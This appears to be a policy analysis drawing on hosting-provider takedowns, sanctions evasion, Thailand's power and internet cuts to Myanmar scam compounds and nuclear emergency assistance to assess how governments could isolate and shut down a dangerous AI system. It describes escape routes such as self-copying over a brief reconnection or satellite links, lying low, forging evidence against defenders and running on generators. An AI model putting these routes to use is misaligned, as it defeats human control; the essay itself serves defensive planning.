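Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of incoming email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Genuine email stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply after the disconnection. The drop varied widely across the provider's filters. One filter, used for only a few customers, rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. It caught as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterwards. A blocklist of known spam sources also caught far less, and its count fell proportionately more than the total.

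These filters had already been catching the botnets' spam. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000 spam messages a day, 800 of them from botnets. Its blocklist stops 760 of those, so customers receive the remaining 40 plus 200 from other sources, or 240 in all. The disconnection cuts botnet spam to 200 messages, of which the blocklist stops 190, so customers now receive 210. Spam sent to the provider has fallen by 60 percent, but spam reaching its customers has fallen by only 12.5 percent.

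Clayton studied one provider, and his data end on November 24, before most of the recovery. But his explanation is general, and Spamhaus gave much the same one. Officials who isolate an AI system would face a similar problem if they judged the isolation by the number of successful attacks. Traffic from the site itself is a better measure, because well-defended targets would notice little change even if the isolation had worked, and a lull in attacks might only mean that the system was waiting.

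### Stark Industries and the link that sanctions missed

The European Union tried a different method against Stark Industries Solutions, a British-registered host founded two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, ran it. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) used its servers to overwhelm websites with traffic.

On May 8, 2025, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reported from a leaked document that the EU was about to sanction the brothers. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reconstructs what happened to the network:

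| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stark's Russian address blocks start moving to a new Moscow company |
| May 8 | News of the planned sanctions leaks |
| May 13–16 | A new Moldovan company registers as a network operator and takes over Stark's main network number |
| May 20 | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers |
| May 29 | The business becomes THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans |
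| June 24 | THE.Hosting gets a new network number |

Recorded Future considers the sanctions largely ineffective because most of the infrastructure kept running under new names. The Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, believes the new Dutch company was a front for those under sanctions, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*.

The sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, a Dutch provider that was one of Stark's two main links to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity had already identified it in May 2024. After the reorganization, MIRhosting was WorkTitans' only upstream provider. The Netherlands clearly had jurisdiction over MIRhosting, and an order to it in May 2025 would at least have forced the network to find another carrier.

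A year later, on May 18, 2026, Dutch investigators arrested the heads of MIRhosting and WorkTitans, searched two data centers and three business sites, and seized more than 800 servers, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, denied supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. MIRhosting said it had received no complaints about the attacks and had paused its service to WorkTitans while it investigated.

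THE.Hosting's network kept running after the raid. *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, by the security company ELLIO, uses data from decoy servers that record attacks. The decoys logged attacks from about 20 THE.Hosting addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was the normal rate. Eight days after the raid, THE.Hosting was still announcing 484 address blocks. The attacks must have come from machines the investigators had not taken, and at least one carrier must still have been passing on THE.Hosting's routes.

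The raid had some effect. About a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had recently seen in use were gone from global routing, and none had reappeared under another network number. Check Point, another security company, reports that the seizure disrupted several unrelated operations, including espionage by an Iranian group. By late October 2026, an automated weekly survey of hostile traffic detected only three active addresses on THE.Hosting's network (kevlar-agent (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting Watch*). That survey uses different sensors from ELLIO's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the network had become much smaller without disappearing.

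### One German carrier behind many hosts

Many bulletproof hosts depend on a few upstream providers. In a report of November 2025, Recorded Future identified more than a dozen high-risk hosts that used aurologic, a carrier based in Langen, near Frankfurt. It found that several could hardly operate without it:

| Host | Address blocks routed through aurologic |
|---|---|
| Aeza International | About half |
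| Railnet, which carried Virtualine | 18 of 19 |
| Global-Data System IT | All 11 |
| Femo IT Solutions | Both |

Railnet's one other block went through Pfcloud, a German host that Recorded Future also lists among the networks linked to aurologic. A host with two carriers may therefore be less independent than it seems, and anyone mapping these connections needs to follow each one at least one step further.

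Because of this concentration, persuading one company could isolate many hosts, but that company can also keep them all connected if it is reluctant to act. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, describes the firm as neutral and says it follows the law when it receives complaints. He told reporters in 2024 that he waits for the authorities to contact him formally because, if he removed every suspect customer, "at some point I won't make any sales."

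The law largely supports him. Under German and EU rules, a carrier generally does not have to monitor its customers unless it actually knows of illegal use. Under its terms, Aurologic forwards a complaint to the customer and may null-route the address if the customer has not resolved the problem within 24 hours. That wait would take up most of the 30 hours that the AI system in the earlier example needed to re-establish itself. But Hofmann's position implies that a formal notice from the German authorities would get a response. A government that could issue one within an hour would have a useful tool, even for servers in another country.

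The host may find another carrier. Aeza came to aurologic after DataCamp, a British-based provider, ended its contract in 2024. Within 24 hours of American sanctions in July 2025, Aeza began moving its US internet addresses to a Serbian company that had registered hours after the announcement. According to VSquare, Aeza could continue to operate in Europe because the EU had not sanctioned it. The automated survey still recorded 8,835 hostile events from Aeza's network in one week of October 2026, nearly all from a single machine.

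### Seizing the servers instead

CyberBunker, the German host whose links Kopp and colleagues mapped, operated from a former NATO bunker. It promised to keep servers online "no matter what," and its customers included an online drug market. In September 2019, 600 armed police officers seized the site.

Bulletproof hosts often change carriers because their carriers keep dropping them. Kopp and colleagues looked for such changes in CyberBunker's routing records from June 2013 until the raid and found none. The same carriers had served it continuously for six years. Cutting it off would have required three companies to act, which looks much easier than storming a bunker. The case suggests that carriers may not act on their own, but it doesn't show that disconnection fails, since nobody seems to have got the three companies to do it.

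Where police can reach the building, seizing servers achieves more than disconnecting them, because it stops the computation and can produce evidence and lead to arrests. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dutch police took about 50 servers from a bulletproof host in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. Disconnection can instead harm an investigation by alerting suspects before police have secured any evidence. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had harmed any investigations into its customers in this way.

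Criminals can also rebuild after a seizure. In June 2026, European police and Microsoft dismantled hundreds of servers and domains used by StealC, a password-stealing program, and other malware. By November, police had to act again, taking down more than 100 StealC servers. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine.

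Seizing only a site's domain name is an even weaker measure. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police seizures of websites that sell attacks on other websites. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 of their domains. More than half of the sites returned under new domain names, with a median delay of one day. All the sites seized in a second wave also came back. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

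The returning sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors because customers struggled to find them or no longer trusted them. An escaped AI system would not have to win back customers, so it could resume as soon as it had computing power and a connection.

### What this means for an AI system

Most of these hosts had servers in the United States, the Netherlands or Germany, whose governments could send police to the sites. The cases therefore test disconnection, but none involves a host state that wanted to act and could not. Such a state might benefit more from disconnection, because foreign carriers could cut off service while it looked for engineers or negotiated access. But it would also be less able to inspect the building for missed links, and it might never manage the shutdown that has to follow.

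A poor country may have only two or three international links, which makes its connections quick to map. But if the dangerous server depends on the national carrier, foreign companies that dropped that carrier could disconnect hospitals and banks across the country. They would have to filter only the server's addresses, which would fail if the system could use another customer's address.

Disconnecting the company would stop the system from attacking anyone outside or renting new machines. But it could still analyze stolen data, try to break encrypted passwords or prepare for reconnection until someone shut it down.

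A single missed link could defeat the disconnection. If a reseller reconnected the site for three hours, about as long as one reconnected McColo, the system could send out two complete copies of itself, at the 67 minutes per copy calculated earlier for a large model.

Disconnecting a hosting company comes too late if the AI model has already been copied elsewhere. The McColo botnets stopped working because their infected computers depended on central servers. A complete copy of an AI model on another machine doesn't depend on the original, so it could keep working after carriers had isolated the original, and the response would have to start again at the new site.

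Upstream disconnection is also much better suited to small hosts than to large ones. After yalishanda disappeared, 84 of the customers' domains moved to Cloudflare, a large and legitimate network company. No carrier would disconnect Cloudflare or Amazon to stop one customer, so if an AI system is running in a major cloud, the cloud provider has to close the account. Carriers matter when the system is with a smaller host that refuses to act, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own machines.

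### Innocent customers and fair procedure

ELLIO warns that a bulletproof host rents the same address space to many unrelated customers, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for which traffic. Some of those customers may be doing nothing illegal. Nesterenko had an obvious interest in saying that closing his company would "harm many people who have done nothing wrong," but the point is reasonable. Intel 471 likewise advises defenders against blocking whole providers just because criminals use them.

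Unlike seizure, disconnection leaves the machines and data intact, and a carrier can reverse it in minutes. After the Dutch raid in May 2026, THE.Hosting told customers that their data could not be recovered. But carriers can rarely be as selective as police when they cut off an entire network. In Limburg, police removed only some of the servers in the data center and did not disclose its location, because lawful customers' machines were there too.

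The decision process is a more serious weakness. Two private companies took McColo offline after seeing a newspaper's evidence, without a court hearing. This was quick and probably right, but the same procedure could disconnect a lawful host if the evidence were wrong or forged. A capable AI system might forge evidence to have a rival or a defender disconnected. A carrier should therefore confirm any disconnection request through a known telephone number.

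Official requests can also be contentious. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* describes a 2026 dispute over a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian provider, which raised the question of how far American legal measures should reach into European infrastructure. A country that hosts data centers might ask the same question if foreign carriers disconnected one of them without telling its government. The carriers would probably break no rule of sovereignty by ending their own service on their own equipment, but calling the host government takes little effort and may reveal another network link.

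A workable rule for emergencies would let a named official order carriers to isolate specified addresses for 72 hours, based on written evidence from someone accountable for it. A judge would review the order within that time, and the issuing state would compensate customers who had no part in the harm. This would be slower than the telephone calls that got McColo disconnected, perhaps by an hour or two if the forms and the duty judge were ready beforehand. But carriers would have less reason to wait for certainty, because the order would protect them from claims by the customers they cut off.

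## Thailand's cut-off of power and internet to compounds in Myanmar

A country that supplies its neighbor with electricity or internet access can cut off the supply without crossing the border. Since 2023, Thailand has several times cut off scam compounds in eastern Myanmar, where thousands of workers, many of them trafficked and held by force, defraud people online. Many of the compounds are in Myawaddy Township, across the Moei River from Thailand, on land controlled by ethnic Karen militias. The main militia, the Karen Border Guard Force, is formally under the command of Myanmar's army.

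The compounds needed electricity from Thailand because Myanmar's grid was unreliable. Under a 1996 cabinet resolution, Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority sold power to companies that distributed it in the border towns. One of those companies belonged to a major in the Border Guard Force, according to *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025), an investigation by Justice For Myanmar, a group that campaigns against Myanmar's army.

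### The cut of June 2023

Myanmar's military government, which had seized power in 2021, asked for the first cut. Its embassy in Bangkok told Thailand that the government would not renew the militia company's contract and wanted the power cut to Shwe Kokko, a town of casinos and scam offices, and to the district around KK Park, another large compound. The utility switched off both lines just after midnight on June 6, 2023. The contract for Shwe Kokko covered 8 megawatts, and the militia's leader had threatened to close the main border crossing if the supply ended, as Phaicharoen and Boonreak report in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*.

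Shwe Kokko already had between five and ten generators. Thailand also cut the internet links soon after the power, but a Thai soldier said in Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar's cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* that the compounds only looked closed. For weeks they seemed idle during the day, but their lights came on at night.

The compounds then grew. Justice For Myanmar found more than a hundred new structures at the main Shwe Kokko site in satellite images taken between December 2022 and December 2024, and the site kept getting brighter at night. Thailand had cut off the electricity but not the fuel for generators. The group saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had supplied fuel to the same militia-owned power company.

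Pinkaew Laungaramsri, a Thai professor whom Brunwasser interviewed for *Final crackdown?*, blames the failure on the gangs' backup power, poor coordination among Thai agencies and a lack of political will. The militia and some Thai officials earned money from the compounds and wanted the power back. Two other lines into Myawaddy stayed in service until 2025.

### Five supply points in February 2025

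Thailand tried again after a Chinese actor was lured to the country in January 2025 and forced to work in a compound. His rescue alarmed Chinese tourists, and Beijing pressed Thailand to act. The electricity authority said it could not cut the supply without a government decision. It also warned it often had to disconnect whole lines, "inevitably affecting legitimate users," according to The Nation's *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries* (2025).

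The Thai government decided on the cut-off on February 4. At 9 the next morning, the utility cut all five of its supply points to Myanmar, which together had provided 20.37 megawatts. Thailand also cut internet links and banned fuel exports to the area. Radio Free Asia reports in *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) that the power sales had earned about 50 million baht ($1.4 million) a month, while scams cost Thais an average of 80 million baht a day.

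Thai intelligence knew that the gangs had prepared generators, but the defense minister expected fuel controls to stop the generators before long, according to The Star's *Myanmar informed of electricity cut but remains silent, says Thai DPM* (2025). Shwe Kokko was lit again the same night, although Bangkok Post's *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025) reported that about 40 percent of its usual lights were out. Tachileik, a town farther north, turned to Laos for electricity. Two days later, Laos announced that it was reducing that supply from 30 megawatts to 13.

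About 7,000 people from 29 countries left the compounds over the following weeks. The Star's *Portable internet helps Asia scam centres bypass blackouts* credits the cut-off with freeing them, but there were other pressures. Chinese officials had visited the border, and Thai investigators were seeking arrest warrants for three senior members of the Border Guard Force.

The cut-off probably helped, mainly by giving the militias a reason to bargain. The Border Guard Force handed over 61 people the day after the cut. On March 1 it asked Thailand to restore power and fuel, arguing that the shortages were hindering rescues, according to Karen News' *Karen BGF Asks Thai Government to End Electricity and Fuel Ban* (2025). Another militia, the DKBA, promised to get the supplies restored and ordered Chinese nationals in illegal businesses to leave the border town of Payathonzu.

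The scams continued after the cut-off. The research group C4ADS examined satellite images of 21 compounds in Myawaddy Township and found construction at 14 of them during 2025, as Kinetz (2025) reports in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*. Some had also added solar panels.

### Hospitals, water and fuel

Residents had fewer alternatives than the gangs. Myawaddy's chamber of commerce warned that patients in intensive care could die if oxygen ran short, and that others were waiting for urgent surgery. More than 20 filling stations closed. The town's governor asked Thailand to restore electricity to hospitals and government offices and to allow one fuel truck for each station, according to The Nation's *Myawaddy pleads for reprieve as crackdown cripples city* (2025). The water purification plants in Payathonzu stopped, as IMNA reports in *Water Shortages Hit Payathonzu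 Township Amid Thai Government’s Power Cut*.

Large parts of Myawaddy had been without grid power since fighting damaged a substation in December 2023. People there already relied on generators and solar panels, so the fuel ban probably hurt them more than the loss of Thai electricity. Within five weeks, the price of fuel had nearly doubled, to 7,000 kyats a liter. In Radio Free Asia's *Thailand's power and fuel cuts hurting ordinary Myanmar residents* (2025), residents said the gangs still got fuel through their connections with armed groups.

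Thailand had foreseen some of this harm and prepared hospitals on its side of the border to take emergency patients. It set a six-month term for the cut, with a review in the first three months, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025). But the defense minister also treated the hardship as pressure on Myanmar, arguing that if it cared about its hospitals and economy, it should not let the gangs operate.

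Local anger at the cut-off is hard to measure. The Nation's *Thousands in Myanmar march to Tak border to protest against power cut* (2025) reported about 3,000 people at a protest in Myawaddy on February 8, but Bangkok Post's *Myanmar residents protest Thai power and fuel cut measures* reported little more than 100.

### From cable to satellite and back

The compounds replaced their internet links with SpaceX's Starlink satellite terminals. The International Justice Mission, which works against human trafficking, counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that this was more than double the number a year earlier. The February cut does not explain all of the growth, because Starlink was already common in the compounds by then and Thailand had cut cables and mobile signals to Shwe Kokko in May 2024.

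In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park and seized 30 Starlink terminals. BBC's *SpaceX says it has cut Starlink services to Myanmar scam camps* reports that SpaceX then announced it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. That total is close to the April count, but the earlier count was six months old and covered only eight of more than 30 compounds along the border. In December, Kinetz found Starlink still working at two compounds. A worker at one said that three of his company's terminals had stopped but a fourth still worked.

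Internet cables also returned. In January 2026, Thai police investigated unusually heavy internet use near the border and found fiber-optic lines running under the Moei River and toward Shwe Kokko, according to The Nation's *Cyber police, NBTC cut cross-border internet links in Tak raids* (2026).

SpaceX imposed much broader restrictions from July 2, 2026, aimed at terminals used outside their authorized country or for too long while roaming. Burma News International explains in *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access* that households, factories and aid groups along the border had come to depend on Starlink because the campaign against the compounds had removed the ordinary connections. The restrictions also reached war zones far from any known scam hub. In an open letter, 255 civil society groups said that people there used the service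 for emergency medicine and warnings of air strikes, the same news network reports in *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*.

The gangs again found another way to get online. On August 17, 2026, Burma News International reported that compounds south of Myawaddy had gone back to cable. Karen News also published the report, as *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. The compounds had been paying up to 300,000 baht for a black-market Starlink terminal, about ten times the retail price, and a resident said that a connection could now barely support two phones. The new cables ran from Myawaddy town through active conflict zones to the foot of Mount Mulayit.

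Other groups had started moving south to Payathonzu in mid-July, according to Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure*. In October, Thai authorities found a high-speed internet line running from Kanchanaburi, the Thai province opposite Payathonzu, to a compound in Myanmar (Tomas, 2026, *Internet Cable Found Running to Myanmar Scam Compound*).

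### Unable or complicit

Experts disagree about why Myanmar's rulers have not closed the compounds. Michael Di Girolamo of C4ADS attributes their growth to the government's "inability to rein in the industry." Jason Tower, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, sees "no real political will to crack down."

Myanmar's army lacks full control of the territory. It relies on the Border Guard Force, a militia, to fight rebels, and could lose an ally by closing the militia's compounds. But the army appears to profit from them. Justice For Myanmar cites an estimate by the United States Institute of Peace that Shwe Kokko alone made $192 million a year, half for the army and half for the militia.

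The history of Shwe Kokko also suggests complicity rather than inability. In 2020, the elected government opened an investigation that halted construction there. Construction resumed after the militia reportedly made a deal with the army weeks before the coup. Under the reported deal, the militia could continue doing business in return for leading military operations in the area.

Later raids support the same conclusion. By mid-December 2025, officials said they had demolished 413 buildings at KK Park. Investigators from the Center for Information Resilience studied images of the first wave of demolition and found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged, many of them with their floors and roofs intact. State television showed a steamroller crushing the scammers' computers. When a rebel group captured another compound that November, it gave 604 phones, computers and other items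 to Thai police as evidence. State media insisted that the army had also collected its evidence properly.

In July 2026, the army announced the demolition of 69 more buildings at Shwe Kokko, which residents dismissed as being for show, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. A month later, Myanmar's president, Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, discussed cross-border crime with the Thai prime minister in Bangkok, according to *Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs joins the meeting* (2026) from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

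The army probably could have done much more in areas run by its allies but would have had to fight for some of the others. Foreign officials dealing with a hosted AI system might likewise find that the host government is unable to reach one building and unwilling to enter another.

Myanmar's consent had little practical effect. In 2023 it gave Thailand diplomatic cover by letting the Thai prime minister call the cut an internal matter of Myanmar, but it did not bind the militia that owned the generators and guarded the compounds. In 2025 Thailand notified Myanmar the night before the cut. The Thai defense minister said Myanmar did not respond, although other Thai officials described prior consultation. Thailand did not need permission to stop selling its own electricity, and the contracts let it cancel on national security grounds.

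### Generators and server halls

AI servers need much steadier power than a call center does. Scam workers can wait out a few hours without power, and their phones have batteries, but a server stops as soon as its power fails. *Thailand's Data Centre Boom and the Power Grid Problem* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) describes a steady, reliable supply as a requirement for each new site. But an AI site would have backup power, so it would probably be at least as well prepared for a cut as Shwe Kokko was.

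How long the site could continue depends on its fuel supply. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. At full load, the approximate daily needs would be:

| Site | Power | Diesel per day | 30,000-liter trucks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hall with about 70 AI servers | 1 MW | 6,000 liters | 0.2 |
| Shwe Kokko's 2023 contract | 8 MW | 48,000 liters | 1.6 |
| All five Thai supply points in 2025 | 20.37 MW | 122,000 liters | 4 |
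| The large Johor campus | 473 MW | 2.8 million liters | 95 |

Cutting both power and fuel would stop the large campus once its tanks were empty, because nobody could smuggle in 95 truckloads of fuel a day. The server hall is the more likely kind of site on militia-held land, and it needs only one truckload every five days, which the militias around Myawaddy could easily arrange.

Satellite links would matter more for an AI system than for a call center. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second per terminal, one terminal could send out the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example in about 56 hours, and ten could do it in less than six. Disabling most of a site's terminals would therefore slow an escape but not prevent it.

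AI equipment is harder to move than a scam company's computers. After the raid on KK Park, one scam company took dozens of workers and their computers to a nearby compound to resume work quickly. The owner of an AI site would need a new building with enough power and cooling. But the owner can send the model out over the network, so outsiders would have to cut every link before cutting the power. Thailand did not do this. Officials discussed the power cut in public for days beforehand, and two days after it they were still promising to finish the internet cuts by the end of the month.

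A neighboring state that supplies electricity could also use its meter data to help find a hidden site. Justice For Myanmar argues that the Thai utility's data should have revealed the compounds, because they ran day and night and raised the minimum load. AI servers in constant use would have a similar effect. A large data center usually has its own power line, which a utility can cut without affecting anyone else. A small server hall might share a line with a hospital, which would then need a generator and fuel before the cut.

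## Nuclear emergency assistance as a model

Thailand could act alone because it supplied the compounds' electricity. If a government wanted to stop a dangerous AI system running in its country but lacked the skill, it would have to invite outsiders in. Governments agreed on the terms of such invitations for radioactive material when they adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system that puts the convention into practice.

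### What the convention settles in advance

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, makes assistance depend on a request. Under Article 2, a state can ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began in another country. The requesting state must specify the help it needs. If it cannot, it and the assisting state decide together what is needed, which suits a government that knows something is wrong but has not identified the problem. A state that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to help.

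Under Article 3, the requesting state has overall direction of the assistance within its territory. The assisting state names someone to supervise its own people and equipment. The requesting state must protect those people and, as far as it can, provide local facilities. Article 4 requires every party to name a contact point that can make requests and accept offers at any hour.

Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. A similar rule for AI would conflict with American "hunt forward" missions, which also gather intelligence.

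Under Article 7, an assisting state can offer help for free or ask to be reimbursed, and it must consider the needs of developing countries when choosing. Article 8 gives visiting personnel immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work and protects their equipment from seizure.

Article 10 on liability favors the assisting party. The requesting state may not sue over damage on its territory, must handle claims by third parties, and pays compensation if the assisting party's personnel die or its equipment is lost. There is an exception for willful misconduct. After consultation, either side can ask in writing at any time to end the assistance.

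### Who has joined, and on what terms

The convention had 129 parties at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, bringing the total to 131. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* gives the same total, which includes four international organizations.

Many parties accepted only some of the terms. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists their reservations under *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*. About twenty states, including France, India, Canada and Thailand, reject the specific immunities in Article 8. More than twenty reject the liability rules altogether, and several others, including China, will not apply them in cases of gross negligence. Many also refuse compulsory arbitration or referral to the International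 Court of Justice.

If a state has rejected the convention's immunities, American law gives that state's teams no better protection than the state would give American teams. The United States also expects repayment unless it says otherwise, so a poor country would need to ask about the cost before accepting American help.

Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam opted out only of the procedures for settling disputes, and the database lists no reservation for Kazakhstan. All four countries have therefore agreed to give visiting nuclear teams immunity and broad protection from liability. They might offer weaker protections to a team that could damage a commercial data center, but their lawyers would already be familiar with the idea.

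### The center, the register and the exercises

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre receives requests around the clock. It can advise the requesting government, offer an initial assessment and pass the request to states that may have the right people. It finds these states through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of specialists and equipment that governments are prepared to lend. The register covers tasks such as finding lost sources, measuring radiation and treating patients, and includes both field teams and support from home, such as laboratory analysis. Once help is found, the parties agree on an assistance action plan that sets out who will do what.

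At the end of 2024, 43 parties, a third of the total, had registered capabilities, and only two of them had added or updated an entry that year. A register can therefore have wide political support and still depend on a minority of members, and some of its entries may be out of date.

The IAEA tests the system often. Its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports 13 exercises in the year to June 2025. The largest simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant and lasted 36 hours. Field teams from eight countries practiced measuring radiation in response to a simulated request from Romania. The agency also regularly tests its emergency communication channels and has been revising its action plan templates in view of recent requests for equipment.

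### Lia: from injury to recovery

One mission to Georgia shows how the parts work together. In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers installed eight small generators to power radio relays between the Enguri hydroelectric plant and another dam then under construction. Each ran on heat from radioactive strontium-90. Work on the second dam stopped, nobody looked after the generators, and by the end of the 1990s someone had taken them apart. Georgian authorities recovered two of the exposed sources in 1998 and two more in 1999.

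On December 2, 2001, three men from the village of Lia were collecting firewood when they found two hot metal cylinders on a forest path. The snow around them had melted. The men spent the night there and used the cylinders as heaters. Within about three and a half hours they felt sick and began to vomit. Two days later one of them saw a local doctor but did not mention the cylinders, and the doctor treated him for suspected poisoning.

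The dates below come from the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014).

| Date | Event | Days since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2001 | A hospital diagnoses radiation sickness | 20 |
| December 23 | Bad weather and an almost impassable road defeat the first search | 21 |
| December 29 | A Georgian team locates and films the cylinders | 27 |
| January 4, 2002 | Georgia asks the IAEA for help | 33 |
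| January 5 | The first IAEA team sets out | 34 |
| January 6–7 | Extreme weather defeats a recovery attempt | 35–36 |
| January 27 | The second IAEA mission begins | 56 |
| February 2–3 | A Georgian-led team recovers the cylinders | 62–63 |
| February 21 | Hospitals in Paris and Moscow admit two of the patients | 81 |

Georgians did most of the work. They built a lead container weighing about 5.5 tonnes, made long-handled tools and adapted an old army truck. They trained 41 people for an operation that needed 24, so that substitutes were ready. The IAEA helped with training and planning, supplied personal radiation meters and checked that the plan met international safety standards.

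The team took three and a half hours to drive the last 18 kilometers behind a tractor. At the site, a supervisor signaled each worker to stop after 40 seconds so that the next could take over. Loading both cylinders took 20 minutes. The highest dose an IAEA meter recorded was 1.16 millisieverts, well below the planned maximum of 10. The one notable equipment problem was the container's lid, which was easy to close on level ground but awkward on the slope, so workers had to stand closer to the open container and for longer.

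The convoy then took the cylinders to a secure store in Tbilisi, the capital (UN News, *Georgia*, 2002). One of the patients treated abroad died in May 2004. From June 2002, an IAEA-supported search looked for other abandoned sources in selected areas of Georgia, but in 2014 the last two sources from the eight generators were still missing.

Of the 62 days from exposure to the start of the recovery, 20 passed before the diagnosis and another 13 before Georgia asked for help. The IAEA took one day to send a team, and the remaining 28 days went into preparing and waiting for a passable road. A faster international response would have saved very little time. Earlier recognition would have saved much more, although the men received their harmful doses on the first night.

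Georgia was not a party to the convention at the time; it joined in 2018. But the convention also lets the IAEA respond to requests from its member states, so Georgia could still get help. An AI arrangement would also need to allow help for countries that had not signed, since a dangerous system might well be running in one of them.

### Project Sapphire: removal by consent

Kazakhstan went further in 1994 and let another country take dangerous material away. After the Soviet Union broke up, a metallurgical plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk still had a large stock of highly enriched uranium left over from a canceled submarine program. Such uranium can be used in nuclear weapons. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* describes how the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, approached the American diplomat Andy Weber in 1993 and offered to sell the uranium.

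American officials believed that Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material, according to the National Security Archive. President Nursultan Nazarbayev's government asked for help in early 1994. American specialists spent several weeks packing the uranium, which left for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on November 21. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the amount as 581 kilograms and says Russia knew about the operation.

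*Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes the trucks leaving the plant at three in the morning. Task & Purpose quotes Kassenova's view that trust between the two governments, above all, made the operation possible. The compensation Kazakhstan received also helped.

The operation took about a year from Mette's offer to the flight. The delay was acceptable because the uranium stayed in its containers while the governments talked. Secrecy also helped, because publicity could have attracted thieves. An AI emergency might not allow that much time, but the bargain could still be useful. A host government or data center owner may be more willing to let others seal or destroy valuable machines if promised payment for them.

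Removing an AI model would also achieve less than removing the 581 kilograms of uranium that went from Kazakhstan to Tennessee, because a model can be copied. If a team took a server's disks, any copies stored elsewhere would remain.

### How often states ask, and how late

Formal requests for nuclear assistance are uncommon. Member states reported 35 events through the IAEA's information system in the year to June 2025, but states can report an event without needing help. Most past assistance missions have dealt with lost or mishandled radioactive sources, as at Lia, and few with reactors.

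Late recognition is a recurring problem. In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. More than two weeks passed before a physicist identified the danger, and four people died. Brazil then received help from several countries, but the contamination had already spread through homes and a scrapyard.

States may also hesitate to tell others about an accident. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl disaster for two days, by which time monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Along with the convention on assistance, governments adopted one on early notification, which had 134 parties at the end of 2024. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan got most of its foreign help through direct arrangements with other governments, mainly the United States, and made little use of the IAEA's register.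 Poorer countries with few technical partners have much more to gain from a central body than wealthy countries with close allies, which may not need one.

These cases cannot show how much the convention speeds up assistance, because countries also helped each other before it existed. At Lia, however, nobody had to spend weeks negotiating who could ask for help, who could come and who would be in charge.

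### Zaporizhzhia: when the requesting state lacks control

The design works less well when the requesting state does not control the site. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant on March 4, 2022. IAEA inspectors did not reach it until September 1. Ukraine's state nuclear company had opposed an earlier visit because it feared it would legitimize the occupation. The inspectors also had to cross a front line, so they needed Russia's cooperation as well as Ukraine's agreement.

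Article 3 is poorly suited to such a case. It makes the requesting state responsible for directing the work and protecting the visitors, and Ukraine could do neither inside the plant. The convention has no rules for how those duties should pass to an occupier, or for how visitors could deal with the occupier without accepting its claim to the territory.

IAEA staff have nevertheless been useful there. They stayed at all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites throughout 2024 and reported on conditions, but they have no authority to operate the plant or order the troops to leave. At a data center in occupied territory, observers with similar limits could confirm whether particular machines still had power, but shutting them down would still depend on whoever held the building.

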